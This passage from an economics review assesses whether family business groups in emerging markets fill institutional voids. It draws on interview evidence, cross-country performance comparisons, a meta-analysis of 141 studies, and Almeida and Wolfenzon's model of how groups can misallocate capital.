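A group that is about to fail has little reason to protect its name. If the family in the example thinks there is a 90% chance that the group will collapse soon whatever it does, the expected loss from cheating falls from $100 million to $10 million, and cheating becomes profitable. Customers who suspect this will leave early, which makes the collapse more likely. *Overcoming Institutional Voids* (Gao, Zuzul and colleagues, 2017) therefore counts resilience, the belief that a firm will survive shocks, as part of its reputation in an emerging market, along with being well known and known for quality. The founder of Sanluis, a Mexican car-parts maker, told an interviewer that orders rose after the 2009 crisis because clients had seen how the company got through it.

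If affiliates use different names and customers don't know who owns them, a scandal at one affiliate hurts only that affiliate, and the loss is again $10 million. The family decides which firms carry its name, so it can leave the name off a business it expects to disappoint customers. Customers have some reason to be wary of an affiliate if a well-known family owns it but won't give it the family name.

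Outsiders must also be able to see who cheated before they can punish it. If only one case in ten is discovered, the expected loss is again $10 million. Dealings between affiliates make cheating harder to see, because a lender can't easily tell whether a borrower had a bad year or passed its money to another affiliate. Khanna and Palepu found in *Emerging Market Business Groups, Foreign Investors, and Corporate Governance* that groups with fewer financial transactions between affiliates were more likely to attract foreign institutional investors. These investors apparently did not consider a group's name enough when they couldn't trace its money.

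### What the leaders of old firms say

Gao and his co-authors started from 69 interviews with founders and leaders of firms in Latin America, Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. The firms were 73 years old on average. The interviewers did not ask about reputation, but the leaders kept bringing it up.

Several business leaders described the name as a way into new businesses. Adi Godrej, chairman of India's Godrej group, said the group had sold cupboards, refrigerators and locks under the family name and later used the name in real estate. The name owed its reputation partly to an accident during the Second World War, when a ship carrying ammunition exploded in the Bombay docks. The explosion destroyed many British safes in nearby offices, but the contents of almost all the Godrej safes survived. Suresh Krishna, who launched the Indian company Sundram Fasteners in the 1960s, had the technology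 to make fasteners but no customers. He belonged to TVS, a trading group that was already 50 years old, and said that as an independent entrepreneur he would have found the journey "100 times more difficult".

A group's good name can also help it in a downturn. When demand for cars fell, the Indian group Mahindra laid off 500 workers without protest, in a country where layoffs often lead to strikes. Its former chairman attributed this to the trust the group had built.

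A group's name can give a partner good reason to trust the group, but no reason to trust the government or the other firms in the market. Alfa, a large Mexican group, went into telecommunications with the American company AT&T, and together they invested a billion dollars. In one of the interviews, Alfa's former chief executive recalled that the promised reforms existed on paper but nobody enforced them, and that AT&T's president refused to spend any more in Mexico.

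Gao and colleagues say they are building a theory rather than testing one, and their interviews couldn't test it. They chose firms because they had survived, so a group that failed despite an equally good reputation would be left out. Leaders may also prefer to credit their reputation over, say, a license that kept competitors out.

Indian rankings suggest limits to how long an established name protects a group. *The Evolution of Concentrated Ownership in India* (Khanna and Palepu, 2005) compares the fifty largest groups in 1939, 1969 and the late 1990s. Tata came first every time, but 43 of the groups on the last list had not been on the 1969 list. Of the fifty largest American companies, 37 were new over the same period. Some of the Indian turnover comes from families dividing their businesses. The Birla group of 1969, for example, had become four groups by the last list. A group can also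 drop out of the top fifty without failing.

### Why affiliates trade with each other

Suppose a parts maker has to spend $3 million on a mold that fits only one customer's cars. Once it has paid for the mold, the customer can demand a lower price, because the parts maker has nobody else to sell those parts to. A contract is supposed to prevent this, but it offers little protection if enforcing it takes a ten-year lawsuit. The parts maker foresees the customer's demand and doesn't buy the mold, even if both firms would have profited from it.

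A family with equal stakes in both firms gains nothing by letting the customer squeeze the parts maker on price, because it loses in the parts maker whatever it gains in the customer. It can also quickly settle an honest dispute about faulty parts. Common control protects the parts maker's other shareholders from the customer, but a family with unequal stakes may order the squeeze itself, and the low price then becomes a form of tunneling at those shareholders' expense.

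Ghatak and Kali (2000), in *Diversified Business Groups in Emerging Economies*, expect firms to trade more within such networks when courts are slow or corrupt. They cite research by John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff showing that private firms in Vietnam deterred cheating through reputation and joint punishment. McMillan, Woodruff and Simon Johnson later studied Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Slovakia and Romania, and found that most of the transactions in their data depended on continuing relationships. Suppliers gave better credit terms to customers they had dealt with for longer, and courts mattered mainly at the start, before the two sides trusted each other.

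This is good evidence that relationships can substitute for courts, but the firms did not need a common owner. Trade associations, or suppliers who gossip about bad customers, can also partly substitute for courts. Relying on relationships can be expensive, though. Many firms in the five countries said they would turn down an unknown supplier offering prices 10% below their current supplier's. A firm that buys $10 million of parts a year would forgo $1 million in annual savings to keep a supplier it trusts.

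The evidence on business groups is thinner. Khanna and Yafeh reasoned that where contracts are hard to enforce, groups should trade more internally and control more successive stages of production (vertical integration). In 2007 they knew of no study that had tested this directly, and data on trade between affiliates were hard to get. They had only a rough index of vertical integration, which estimates how much of one firm's inputs would normally come from another firm's industry, averaged over all pairs of firms in a group.

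The index was 0.08 in the Philippines, where institutions were poor, which fits the argument. But it was 0.06 in Chile, which had little corruption, and only 0.04 in Indonesia. Khanna and Yafeh called the data dubious. The index also averages over every pair of firms, so it can fall when a group adds firms, even if the original firms trade exactly as before. For example, a group of three firms has an index of 0.1 if one pair has a figure of 0.3 and the other two pairs have zero. Adding two unrelated firms brings the number of pairs to ten and lowers the index to 0.03. The index also reflects what industries usually buy from each other, not what the affiliates actually bought.

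Khanna and Yafeh mention two other studies with differing results. One found no relation across countries between contracting costs and vertical integration, after adjusting for financial development and industry mix. The other found more integration in Chinese provinces with weak property rights, but it didn't separate integration within a single firm from integration across a group. Groups' stated motives also give the argument little support. Thailand's CP Group controlled many stages of food production, but like Astra, it gave reasons for doing so other than unreliable contracts.

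Internal trade was common in the large South Korean chaebol, but South Korea ranks relatively high on contract enforcement in the World Bank data that Khanna and Yafeh used. Slow courts are a good reason for affiliates to trade with each other, but none of this evidence shows that they were the main reason.

### What groups did when markets opened

If groups exist to do the work of missing institutions, they should have less to do when a country frees its markets. Khanna and Palepu (1999), in *Policy Shocks, Market Intermediaries, and Corporate Strategy*, collected data from 18 large groups in Chile (1987–1997) and India (1990–1997) while both countries were deregulating. They asked the groups about their attempts to act as intermediaries, doing for their affiliates what outside specialists do in a richer country.

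The groups reported doing more of this. They also expanded their range of businesses and strengthened the social and economic ties between affiliates, and some evidence suggested that affiliates' profits and share prices improved along with these changes. Khanna and Palepu suggest that deregulation had not yet made it cheaper to do business with outsiders, because intermediaries develop slowly. A rating agency, for example, needs years to build a credible record, far longer than a government needs to abolish a permit.

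According to Khanna and Yafeh, the answers suggested that groups benefited more from their advantages in product and labor markets than in capital markets. One likely reason is that financial markets were reformed sooner. Chile began deregulating its financial system in 1974, and by 2000 Ghatak and Kali ranked its capital markets among the most efficient in the world. Foreign funds can also bring money into a newly opened stock market quickly, while training managers or building a brand that shoppers trust takes much longer. This explanation fits Chile better than India, where financial reform had only just started.

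The survey relied on a small sample of 18 large, successful groups, whose leaders had an interest in describing their work as a service. The growth in India also has a simpler explanation. The government had restricted existing companies from expanding, and once it relaxed such rules, groups would have grown whether or not they were filling a void. Khanna and Palepu's other Chilean study found that the benefits of group membership shrank in those years, so Chilean groups may have been working harder for a smaller advantage.

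### Groups as founders of new firms

A shared name is most useful to a firm that has no record of its own. An unknown founder has few future sales to lose, so customers and banks have little reason to believe his promises. A new affiliate can offer the whole group's name as security and get money and experienced managers from the other affiliates.

Khanna and Yafeh suggested in 2005 that groups might have more in common with private equity firms, which buy and build up companies, than with conglomerates. Venture capital firms do something similar for start-ups, supplying money, advice and a name that reassures others. Their main example is the Tata group's arm Tata Industries, which they compare to a venture capitalist more patient than most American funds. In 1993, the Tata group had 21 companies on the Bombay Stock Exchange, more than any other group, and by 2000 its interests included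 steel, trucks, tea, watches, cars and software.

In their history of Indian ownership, Khanna and Palepu argue that at least some Indian families have consistently used their groups to launch new ventures, and that families either reinvented themselves this way or failed and were replaced by others. They regard software as a hard test because a group's money, managers and influence with regulators gave it little or no advantage there. Groups still became prominent in software, and independent entrepreneurs could also enter. This suggests that groups can found competitive firms without a protected market, but it also means that filling voids can't fully explain their success.

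Business groups differ most from venture capital funds in how an investment ends. A venture capital fund normally has to sell its stakes within about ten years and return the money, and its investors can then decide whether to trust it with more. A family can keep a new affiliate forever and, in a pyramid, can pay for it with cash that partly belongs to other shareholders. This lets the family wait longer for a steel mill or a car factory to become profitable, but it can also keep funding a bad project for longer, because no outside investor has to approve more funding. The Birla group came closer to the venture capital model when it helped its employees found firms and later spun those firms off.

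## Whether affiliates do better where institutions are weak

Affiliates should be more profitable than stand-alone firms if the group's money, managers and name are worth more to them than the cost of supporting a central office and sometimes rescuing one another. The defense therefore implies that affiliation is worth more where institutions are weaker, but not that affiliates always do better than stand-alone firms.

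### What the usual comparison measures

An equation like this one covers most of the research:

performance = *k* + *g* × (affiliate) + *h* × (affiliate × weakness of institutions) + controls.

"Affiliate" is 1 for an affiliate and 0 for a stand-alone firm, and the controls include the firm's size, age, industry and country. Performance is usually Tobin's Q or the return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the firm's assets. If the defense is right, *h* should be positive. But *g*, the effect of affiliation where institutions work well, can be negative, since a group still has costs there and provides little that firms can't buy elsewhere.

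Suppose institutional weakness runs from 0 to 1, *g* is −2 percentage points of return on assets and *h* is 5. Affiliates then earn 2 points less than unaffiliated firms in the country with the best institutions, 3 points more in the country with the worst, and the same at a weakness of 0.4. The average difference depends on which countries researchers studied, so a small or negative average is not evidence against the defense of groups as responses to institutional voids.

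Even a well-measured gap in one country can mislead, because groups choose their affiliates. Suppose five of ten firms earn 12% on their assets and five earn 4%. A group buys two of the better firms and changes nothing about them. Its affiliates earn 12%, while the remaining eight firms average 7%, so group membership appears to add 5 percentage points. The bias can also go the other way, as when a family takes on weak firms and places them low in a pyramid. Khanna and Yafeh add that groups list only some of their affiliates on the stock exchange, so a comparison of listed firms leaves out the rest, which may perform better or worse.

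Controllers can also move profit between affiliates. A listed affiliate with $100 million in assets that would earn $10 million at market prices may report only $6 million if it sells its goods too cheaply to an unlisted affiliate. A study of listed firms would then record a return of 6% instead of 10% and miss the $4 million moved to the unlisted affiliate. Including both firms doesn't fully solve the problem, because a transfer changes a smaller firm's return more. Moving $2 million from a firm with $100 million in assets to one with $20 million lowers the first firm's return by 2 percentage points and raises the second's by 10, so the simple average rises by 4 points even though the group has earned nothing extra.

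Share prices reflect what minority shareholders expect to receive, so a productive firm can trade at a discount because its controller takes part of the revenue. A discount may therefore indicate diversion rather than bad management.

The comparison also doesn't measure the wedge between control and ownership. The variable "affiliate" is 1 whether the family holds 90% of a firm's cash-flow rights or 4%, and many groups are not pyramids. So neither a premium nor a discount for affiliates shows whether control with little ownership is justified.

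### Returns in emerging markets in the 1990s

In *Estimating the performance effects of business groups in emerging markets*, Khanna and Rivkin (2001) compared firms in 14 countries, using data mostly from local sources. They tested whether affiliates were more or less profitable than other firms and whether firms in the same group earned similar returns. Groups affected the pattern of profits in 12 of the 14 markets, and the group a firm belonged to mattered about as much as its industry.

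According to *Business Group Affiliation, Performance, Context, and Strategy* (Carney, Gedajlovic and colleagues, 2011), Khanna and Rivkin found that affiliation helped in six markets, hurt in three and made no clear difference in five. Since groups mattered in 12 markets but the average affiliate differed from other firms in only nine, at least three markets must have had some groups that did well and others that did badly. In such markets, which group a firm belongs to is a much better guide to its profits than whether it is an affiliate.

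Khanna and Yafeh published median returns for 12 emerging markets. Each country's figures come from the year in which their data covered the most firms, usually in the 1990s.

| Country | Affiliates' median return on assets | Stand-alone firms' median return | Difference in points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 5.9% | 2.2% | +3.7 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Philippines | 7.3% | 4.0% | +3.3 | No |
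| Israel | 6.3% | 3.9% | +2.4 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| India | 11.7% | 9.6% | +2.1 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Mexico | 8.2% | 6.1% | +2.1 | No |
| Brazil | 3.3% | 1.8% | +1.5 | Only at the 10% level |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.1% | −0.3 | No |
| Indonesia | 7.3% | 7.8% | −0.5 | No |
| Taiwan | 5.1% | 6.2% | −1.1 | No |
| Thailand | 2.9% | 4.4% | −1.5 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Turkey | 24.6% | 26.3% | −1.7 | No |
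| Argentina | 3.9% | 7.8% | −3.9 | Only at the 10% level |

Affiliates had a higher median return than stand-alone firms in six countries and a lower one in the other six. Some of these gaps are large, as in India, where the median affiliate return was higher by $2.1 million a year on $100 million of assets. The split doesn't follow the quality of institutions. Affiliates had the higher median in both Israel, where contract enforcement was relatively efficient, and the Philippines, where it was poor. They had the lower one in South Korea, which enforced contracts fairly well, and in Argentina, which did not. Khanna and Yafeh found no better match with countries' legal traditions or financial development.

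The medians don't adjust for firm size or anything else, which is a serious problem in Chile, where affiliates were much larger than other firms. The Argentine sample had only 25 firms. But Khanna and Yafeh say that regressions with controls give similarly ambiguous results, so the crude method alone can't explain the lack of a pattern.

In the same data, affiliates' returns varied less from year to year than those of unaffiliated firms in nine of the 12 countries. The exceptions were Chile, India and Mexico, where affiliates were also more profitable, so part of the premium there may be a reward for risk. Conversely, a Korean or Taiwanese affiliate may have given up some profit for stability. A family with most of its wealth in the group would value that stability more than an outside shareholder who can spread money over many firms. Steadier profits could also just reflect size, since large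 firms tend to have several products and many customers.

### Diversified firms in rich and poor countries

Evidence on diversification gives more support to the institutional-voids argument. Khanna and Yafeh describe a 2003 study by Fauver and colleagues, who compared the stock-market values of diversified and focused firms in many countries. Diversified firms traded at a discount in rich countries with developed financial markets, but at no discount, and sometimes at a premium, in poor countries. Claessens and colleagues found a similar pattern within East Asia that year, using both share prices and accounting data. Diversification was associated with a premium in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, and with a discount in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

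There is similar evidence from American history. In the 1960s, when American financial markets were less developed, investors did not punish companies for buying firms in unrelated industries. The buyers' shareholders did especially well when the acquired firm had been short of cash. Early in the twentieth century, firms with J. P. Morgan's men on their boards traded at a premium, though the bank may simply have picked good firms.

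But the two international studies are about firms that operate in several industries, not business groups. The difference matters in Thailand, where diversified firms had a premium but the median affiliate earned 1.5 points less than the median stand-alone firm. The samples and methods differ, so these two results don't strictly contradict each other.

The American discount is also less certain now. Later research found that firms that diversify often differ from other firms beforehand, so diversification may not have caused their low value. Selection of this kind could also produce a premium in Indonesia.

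### What 141 studies add up to

Carney and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the estimates of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. They collected 141 studies, 39 of them unpublished, of affiliates and other firms in 28 countries, with 284 estimates of the correlation between affiliation and performance. The average correlation was −0.02, which was statistically significant but means that affiliation accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance (0.02 squared). The average was −0.03 for accounting measures such as return on assets, and −0.01, not significantly different from zero, for measures based on market value.

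Just over half of the estimates came from Japan and South Korea, so the average reflects those two countries more than it reflects emerging markets. The estimates also varied much more than chance would explain. Results for individual countries are more informative, although many are based on very little data.

| Country | Average correlation | Estimates | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +0.17 | 4 | Yes |
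| Chile | +0.07 | 10 | Yes |
| Turkey | +0.06 | 11 | Yes |
| Indonesia | +0.04 | 3 | Yes |
| Hong Kong | +0.03 | 9 | Yes |
| India | +0.02 | 21 | No |
| China | +0.01 | 14 | No |
| Taiwan | 0.00 | 15 | No |
| South Korea | −0.02 | 56 | Yes |
| Japan | −0.07 | 87 | Yes |
| Nigeria | −0.21 | 2 | Yes |
| Pakistan | −0.23 | 3 | Yes |

Japan's discount and the premiums in Chile and Turkey fit the defense. Sweden, Nigeria and Pakistan contradict it, since affiliates did best in Sweden, which has excellent institutions, and worst in the other two, which have very weak ones. These extremes are a poor basis for a theory because the samples were small, with 296 observations for Sweden, 186 for Nigeria and 498 for Pakistan, compared with about 89,000 for India. In a later review, Carney, Estrin, van Essen and Shapiro write that the prediction held in India, Israel and South Africa, but the country results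 don't support this. The Indian average was not significant, and the only estimates for Israel and South Africa were −0.01 and −0.02.

To find out which institutions matter, the researchers compared the estimates with measures of each country's finance, law and labor market. This comparison is the closest this research comes to estimating *h*.

| Measure of institutions | How affiliates fared where it was weaker |
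|---|---|
| Size of the stock market relative to the economy | Relatively better |
| Ease of borrowing | Relatively better |
| General level of education | Relatively better |
| Number of accredited business schools | Relatively better |
| Quality of business schools | Relatively better, on weaker evidence |
| Rule of law | Relatively worse, on weaker evidence |
| Legal protection against self-dealing by insiders | No clear difference |
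| Enforcement of commercial contracts | No clear difference |
| Railroads, ports, electricity and phone lines | No clear difference |

The results for finance and labor support the defense. The result for stock markets is also large by the standards of this literature. The estimated correlation is 0.06 lower in a country whose stock market is worth twice its annual output than in one whose stock market is worth the same as its annual output. That difference is three times the overall average.

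The results for law go against the defense. An affiliate in a country with slow courts should benefit from trading within its group, but the meta-analysis found that affiliates did relatively worse where the rule of law was weak. Carney and colleagues suggest that tunneling and propping do more damage where the law gives outsiders little protection. Weak courts may thus make a group more useful to its affiliates while making it easier for the family to take the gains. A comparison of profits shows only the net result, so it could miss a real benefit from trading within the group.

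These estimates warrant caution. The regression used 263 correlations, but they came from fewer than 28 countries, and all those from one country, such as India, share the same institutions. That leaves little information for separating the effects of nine measures that tend to vary together. The number of business schools is a raw count, so it is higher in large countries. It also covers only schools accredited by one American-based association, the kind of measure that Bothello, Nason and Schnyder criticized.

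Affiliates also borrowed more than other firms, diversified more and, after the researchers adjusted for size and age, exported a smaller share of their sales. Firms with more debt or more diversification performed worse, and once the researchers took all these strategies into account, the remaining discount was too small to distinguish from zero. The strategies may therefore explain the discount, but this doesn't show that the affiliates would have done better with less debt. A firm may borrow heavily because its profits are too low to pay for its investment.

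Some studies measure the performance of whole groups, so profits moved between affiliates don't distort the results. In these studies, larger groups performed slightly better, but among groups of the same size, those in more industries performed worse. Carney and colleagues conclude that a wide range of businesses is a burden of operating in some countries rather than an advantage. This fits poorly with the theory that diversified groups fill more voids, and with Khanna and Palepu's finding that in India and Chile, diversification was associated with higher profits once it passed a certain level. An average over all groups could hide such a threshold.

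### When the premium shrinks

Following one country through reform avoids some of these problems because its history, culture and legal tradition stay roughly the same. The defense's clearest case is Chile, where Khanna and Palepu found that the benefits of group affiliation shrank, measured by both profits and share prices, while market institutions were developing.

Chang and Choi found in 1988 that affiliates of South Korea's chaebol had been more profitable than other Korean firms during the 1980s. Lee and colleagues reported in 2001 that investors valued affiliates at a premium until the early 1990s, but at a discount from around 1994. Financial liberalization may have removed the chaebol's main advantage by giving other firms access to capital.

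Khanna and Yafeh list other possible causes. The crisis of 1997–98 led the government to change its treatment of the chaebol, and founders were handing over to their children, who may have been worse managers. Other researchers blamed cheap, often state-subsidized debt for encouraging chaebol to expand too much. Campbell and Keys, for instance, found that affiliates in the 1990s had lower profits but faster sales growth, and that executives' performance had little connection to their chance of losing their jobs.

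A crisis that began in 1997 can't have started a discount in 1994, although it may have prolonged one. Overexpansion and succession within the families fit the timing about as well as liberalization does. A discount in share prices can also appear just because investors learn about transfers that had been going on for years. Khanna and Yafeh think researchers have chosen among these causes somewhat arbitrarily.

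The average also hides the difference between Samsung, which did very well, and Daewoo, which collapsed. Both were diversified chaebol in the same country, so better financial markets alone can't easily explain why their results differed so much.

The 2017 review by Carney and colleagues cites three more studies, all published in 2008 or 2009, in which affiliates' performance slowly deteriorated as institutions improved. They cover India (Zattoni, Pedersen and Kumar), China (Carney, Shapiro and Tang) and South Korea (Lee, Peng and Lee). But the review also cites four studies from two of the same countries, India and South Korea, in which affiliates' performance could improve as institutions got stronger. Three of those four were published in 2012 or later.

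The 2011 meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter either. With controls for each country's institutions, the correlation between affiliation and performance fell by about 0.003 a year, or 0.03 in a decade. Without those controls, there was no significant trend. The simple average rose from −0.04 in data from before the Asian crisis to −0.02 in data from after it, which is the wrong direction for the defense. But the mix of countries changed between the periods, so neither figure cleanly measures what happened to a typical affiliate.

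These estimates are a poor guide to where India and South Korea stand now, because the meta-analysis stops before 2011 and most of the single-country studies describe the 1990s and 2000s. The pooled figures show no reliable premium in India and a very small discount in South Korea. More recent Korean evidence shows that affiliates kept investing more than similar stand-alone firms did during the pandemic, but not whether they earn more in an ordinary year.

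### Groups that stayed

A premium can shrink without the group breaking up, because a controlling family has reasons to keep a group that no longer raises its affiliates' profits. The prediction that groups will dissolve therefore has to be tested separately. Carney and colleagues used the samples of many earlier studies to estimate how the share of firms affiliated with groups changed over time. Affiliates became less common in Chile, South Korea, Russia and Turkey, but more common in China, India, Japan, Taiwan and eight other countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore. Groups were not systematically rarer in richer countries.

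These figures describe research samples, which change between studies. A study of large listed firms will contain more affiliates than a study of small ones, so a country's share of affiliates can appear to rise because researchers used different data. But the result would have to be badly wrong for the prediction to hold, because groups are still common in Belgium, Germany and Sweden, which have long had good courts and banks.

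Groups have also come back after governments abolished them. The American occupation authorities broke up Japan's family-owned groups, the zaibatsu, after 1945, but new groups without controlling families, the keiretsu, had formed by the early 1950s. Tax changes and a 1935 law against pyramids of utility companies ended the American groups of the 1930s. Neither country's groups seem to have disappeared because markets had taken over their functions. Taiwanese groups diversified further, possibly for tax reasons, over three decades that included a period of deregulation.

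Manikandan and Ramachandran offered an explanation in 2015 based on Indian groups, which they called a "stable and effective alternative form of organizing diverse businesses". If they are right, a group's advantages come partly from its form, in which separate firms can each pursue their own business and still draw on the others. Better credit rating or faster courts would then remove only some of those advantages. The French evidence on workers fits this view, since groups there saved on hiring and dismissal in a country with few of the usual institutional voids.

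If groups help both where institutions are weak and where they are strong, they are easier to defend, but the theory of institutional voids is less important. The theory is also harder to test, because almost any premium will count in the groups' favor. To test it, researchers need to specify which advantages survive reform and which do not.

Siegel and Choudhury think India's oldest business groups have accumulated marketing and technology skills that have helped them expand abroad. Such skills could outlast the conditions in which a group acquired them. For example, a group that learned to build a brand when customers could trust few sellers still has that brand when product testing improves.

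### Bringing in the state

The 2017 review proposes that a group's fate depends on how strong the state is and how well the group can adapt. In this scheme, a strong state can build market institutions and work with business leaders without depending on any particular set of them, and an adaptable group develops skills that remain useful as markets mature.

| | The group adapts | The group does not adapt |
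|---|---|---|
| Strong state | It competes at home and abroad, like Samsung | It collapses or another group absorbs it, like Daewoo |
| Weak state | It moves its business abroad, like Indonesia's Salim | It lives off political patrons or the state takes it over, like Malaysia's Renong |

On this view, the institutional-voids account is correct only for groups in strong states that cannot adapt, since those groups disappear. The account in which powerful groups entrench themselves applies to groups in weak states that cannot adapt. Even in weak states, political protection may not last. Renong became Malaysia's largest group in five years under the finance minister's sponsorship, then declined when he fell from favor. Raymond Fisman found in 2001 that companies connected to Indonesia's President Suharto lost market value when reports emerged that he was ill.

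A group from a country with weak institutions can do much of its business abroad. First Pacific, the Hong Kong subsidiary of Indonesia's Salim group, had about $7 billion in international assets and 66,000 employees, only 36 of whom worked in Hong Kong. Profits earned abroad provide little evidence about Indonesia's institutions, but a database might still list the firm as an affiliate of an Indonesian group.

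The scheme is useful for showing that reform can produce more than one outcome, but it is better at classifying cases than predicting them, because people usually judge a group adaptable only after it has survived. The state's strength is also a matter of judgment. Carney and colleagues use the Mexican cement maker Cemex, which sold its unrelated businesses after the North American free trade agreement threatened its home market, as an example of adaptation in a strong state. Yet the former head of Alfa, another Mexican group, complained that his government's reforms existed only on paper. South African Breweries appears in the review both as a group that refocused at home and as one that escaped abroad.

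Exports are a demanding measure of how well affiliates do, because foreign customers have no obligations to the family that controls a group, and the family's protected home market doesn't help it abroad. *Initiating internationalization* (2022) uses a large sample of firms from countries that earlier research had neglected. It jointly estimates which firms belong to groups and how much firms export. Groups did select better firms, but after accounting for that, affiliates still exported more, and their advantage was smaller in countries with stronger institutions.

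This is better support for the defense than most of the profit comparisons, because it addresses selection directly. However, the first equation can't account for qualities that the data don't record. If groups choose firms for such a quality, the second equation's estimate of the group effect will still include that quality's influence. The result also differs from the 2011 meta-analysis, in which affiliates exported a smaller share of their sales. The meta-analysis covered different countries, and its figure was not adjusted for selection.

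*Initiating internationalization* attributes the advantage to groups' nonmarket capabilities, their skill in dealing with governments and other parts of society outside the market. An exporter may need a customs permit, a reliable port and a subsidized loan, all of which a large group can get more easily than a small firm. The group is filling a void if officials would otherwise give nobody a permit on time, but its exports reflect political influence if officials delay everybody else at the group's request.

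Market and political institutions could affect affiliates differently. Better markets might make a group's business skills more valuable, since the group could combine them with outside credit, suppliers and transport. More democratic politics might make its political connections less valuable. A single score for "institutional quality" would mix these effects, which could cancel out.

### Which predictions hold up

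The meta-analysis and the export study give reasonable support to the idea that affiliates do relatively better where capital and trained people are scarce, and studies of how groups move money and workers suggest how this could happen. The performance data do not support the same claim about weak courts. Shrinking premiums are well documented in Chile, but the evidence from India conflicts and the evidence from South Korea is open to too many explanations. The expectation that groups will dissolve once institutions improve has failed in too many countries to serve as a general rule.

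A convincing test would need a change in one institution that reached some firms before others, for reasons unrelated to the groups. Suppose a government opens a credit registry in the north of a country three years before the south, while tariffs and licensing rules stay the same everywhere. If the affiliates' premium falls from 3 points to 1 in the north and from 3 points to 2.5 in the south, the registry accounts for about 1.5 points of the north's 2-point fall, because the south's premium fell by 0.5 points without it. Researchers would have to record which firms belonged to a group before anyone knew about the registry, and include unlisted affiliates so that moving profits between firms could not produce the result.

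It would also matter whose profits changed. If groups had been making up for missing credit information, a credit registry should first help stand-alone firms borrow, and the premium would shrink as they caught up. If groups had been profiting from political favors, the registry should make little difference to the premium, while the end of licensing should cut affiliates' profits. Competition complicates this, because stand-alone firms that can now borrow may take customers from affiliates. Even so, reporting profits separately for affiliates and stand-alone firms is more informative than reporting only the difference.

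To measure the effect of the wedge between the family's control and its cash-flow rights, the test would have to compare affiliates of the same group in which the family holds different cash-flow rights. If the registry helps stand-alone firms catch up as much with affiliates the family mostly owns as with those where it bears a twentieth of the losses, the group was supplying something useful and the wedge explains little of the affiliates' advantage.

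## What groups cost firms and people outside them

Comparing affiliates with stand-alone firms is fair only if groups have no effect on the stand-alone firms. If groups make it harder for other firms to raise money or enter a market, those firms' lower earnings appear in the data as a group premium. Affiliates can therefore outperform stand-alone firms even in a country that would be richer without groups.

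### When a good choice for the group is a bad one for the economy

In *Should Business Groups be Dismantled?* (2004; journal version 2006), Almeida and Wolfenzon assumed that groups always move money to their own best projects (winner-picking). They showed that the economy can still use its capital less well, because the best project may belong to someone outside the group.

In a hypothetical economy, the only unit of capital is in a failing project that will yield 0.6. A second project could turn the unit into 1.2, and a third could turn it into 1.6. The third project's owner has no money of his own, and investors can count on only half of his revenue, so he can promise at most 0.8 for the capital.

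If the three projects have different owners, the owner of the failing one chooses between promised returns of 0.6 and 0.8. It hands its capital to the project offering 0.8, and the economy produces 1.6. But if one family controls the first two projects, it can move capital between them without relying on anyone's promise. It keeps the capital because its own second project returns 1.2, more than the 0.8 the outsider offers. The economy then produces 1.2, although the family has made the best choice available to it.

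The result depends on how much of the outsider's revenue investors can count on.

| Share of revenue investors can count on | Most the outsider can promise | Output if the failing project's owner stands alone | Output if a group owns the first two projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.48 | 0.6 (he keeps the capital) | 1.2 (it uses the capital itself) |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.6 (he releases it) | 1.2 (it uses the capital itself) |
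| 80% | 1.28 | 1.6 (he releases it) | 1.6 (it releases it) |

The group does harm when the share is between 37.5% and 75%. Below that range, the outsider can't outbid even the failing project, so a mediocre project inside the group is the best available use of the capital. Above it, he can outbid the group's own project. Almeida and Wolfenzon therefore expect groups to do the most harm at intermediate levels of financial development, where outside finance could fund good firms if enough capital reached it. The range depends on the projects. In their own example, with yields of 1, 3 and 5, it runs from 20% to 60%.

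The group could try to buy the outsider's firm. But if the project needs him, he can demand a share of the revenue later, so the group will pay less for the firm today. If he can demand half of it, the firm is worth only 0.8 to the group, and buying it is no better than lending to him.

The cost comes from common control and does not depend on a gap between control and ownership. A family that owned every share of both its projects would make the same choice. A law against pyramids would not remove the cost if the family kept moving money between firms it owned directly.

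### How the cost reaches firms that never deal with a group

In the example, nobody else has capital to lend. In Almeida and Wolfenzon's full model, other investors have plenty, but groups can still keep good firms from raising money.

The full model has many entrepreneurs, each with one project and one unit of capital. They stay alone or form groups of two before learning whether each project is bad, mediocre or good. Investors can lend to these firms or choose an ordinary investment whose return falls as more money goes into it.

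Suppose 40 of every 100 projects turn out to be bad. If every firm stands alone, the owners of the bad projects offer 40 units of capital to the market. If every firm belongs to a group of two, a group offers capital only when both its projects are bad, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The market then gets 16 units, and the other 24 go to good projects in the same groups as the bad ones.

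When less money goes into the ordinary investment, its return stays higher, perhaps 0.85 per unit instead of 0.75. A stand-alone firm that can promise investors at most 0.80 would have raised money when the alternative returned 0.75 but gets none at 0.85, even though no group has refused it a loan or lobbied against it.

Some of the 24 units go to good projects inside groups, and the economy loses nothing on those. The loss comes when groups put capital into mediocre projects while better firms outside go without. Larger groups should be less prone to this because they are more likely to have a good project. If a fifth of projects are good, a group with two projects has at least one good one 36% of the time, and a group with ten has one 89% of the time. But one good project can absorb only so much money, and a larger group is also less likely to release any to outside firms.

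The model rules out cross-subsidies, which makes groups look better than they are, because a group that subsidizes its weak affiliates would release even less capital. But the model, like the earlier one of pyramids, assumes that everyone knows how good each project is. If investors can't tell a good outside firm from a bad one, capital that a group releases may not reach the good one.

The effect also matters only if groups control a large part of the economy. Almeida and Wolfenzon cite two 2002 studies suggesting they often do. The 15 largest family groups controlled more than a fifth of listed corporate assets in eight of nine Asian countries and nine of 13 Western European ones.

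### Why such groups would not break up by themselves

Khanna and Palepu expected groups to dissolve once market institutions were in place. In Almeida and Wolfenzon's model, groups can persist even when everyone would be better off without them, because each firm's best choice depends on what the others do.

When most firms belong to groups, little capital reaches the outside market. An entrepreneur who leaves a group will probably struggle to raise money, so she stays. When few firms belong to groups, the outside market has plenty of capital, and joining a group isn't worth the cost of running a more complicated organization. A country could settle into either pattern under the same laws. Government favors make the first pattern more likely by lowering the net cost of running a group.

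Groups can also weaken the case for reform. In the one-unit example, raising the share of revenue that investors can count on from 30% to 50% increases output from 0.6 to 1.6 if all owners stand alone. If the group exists, output stays at 1.2 until the share passes 75%, so voters could reasonably conclude that the increase to 50% has failed.

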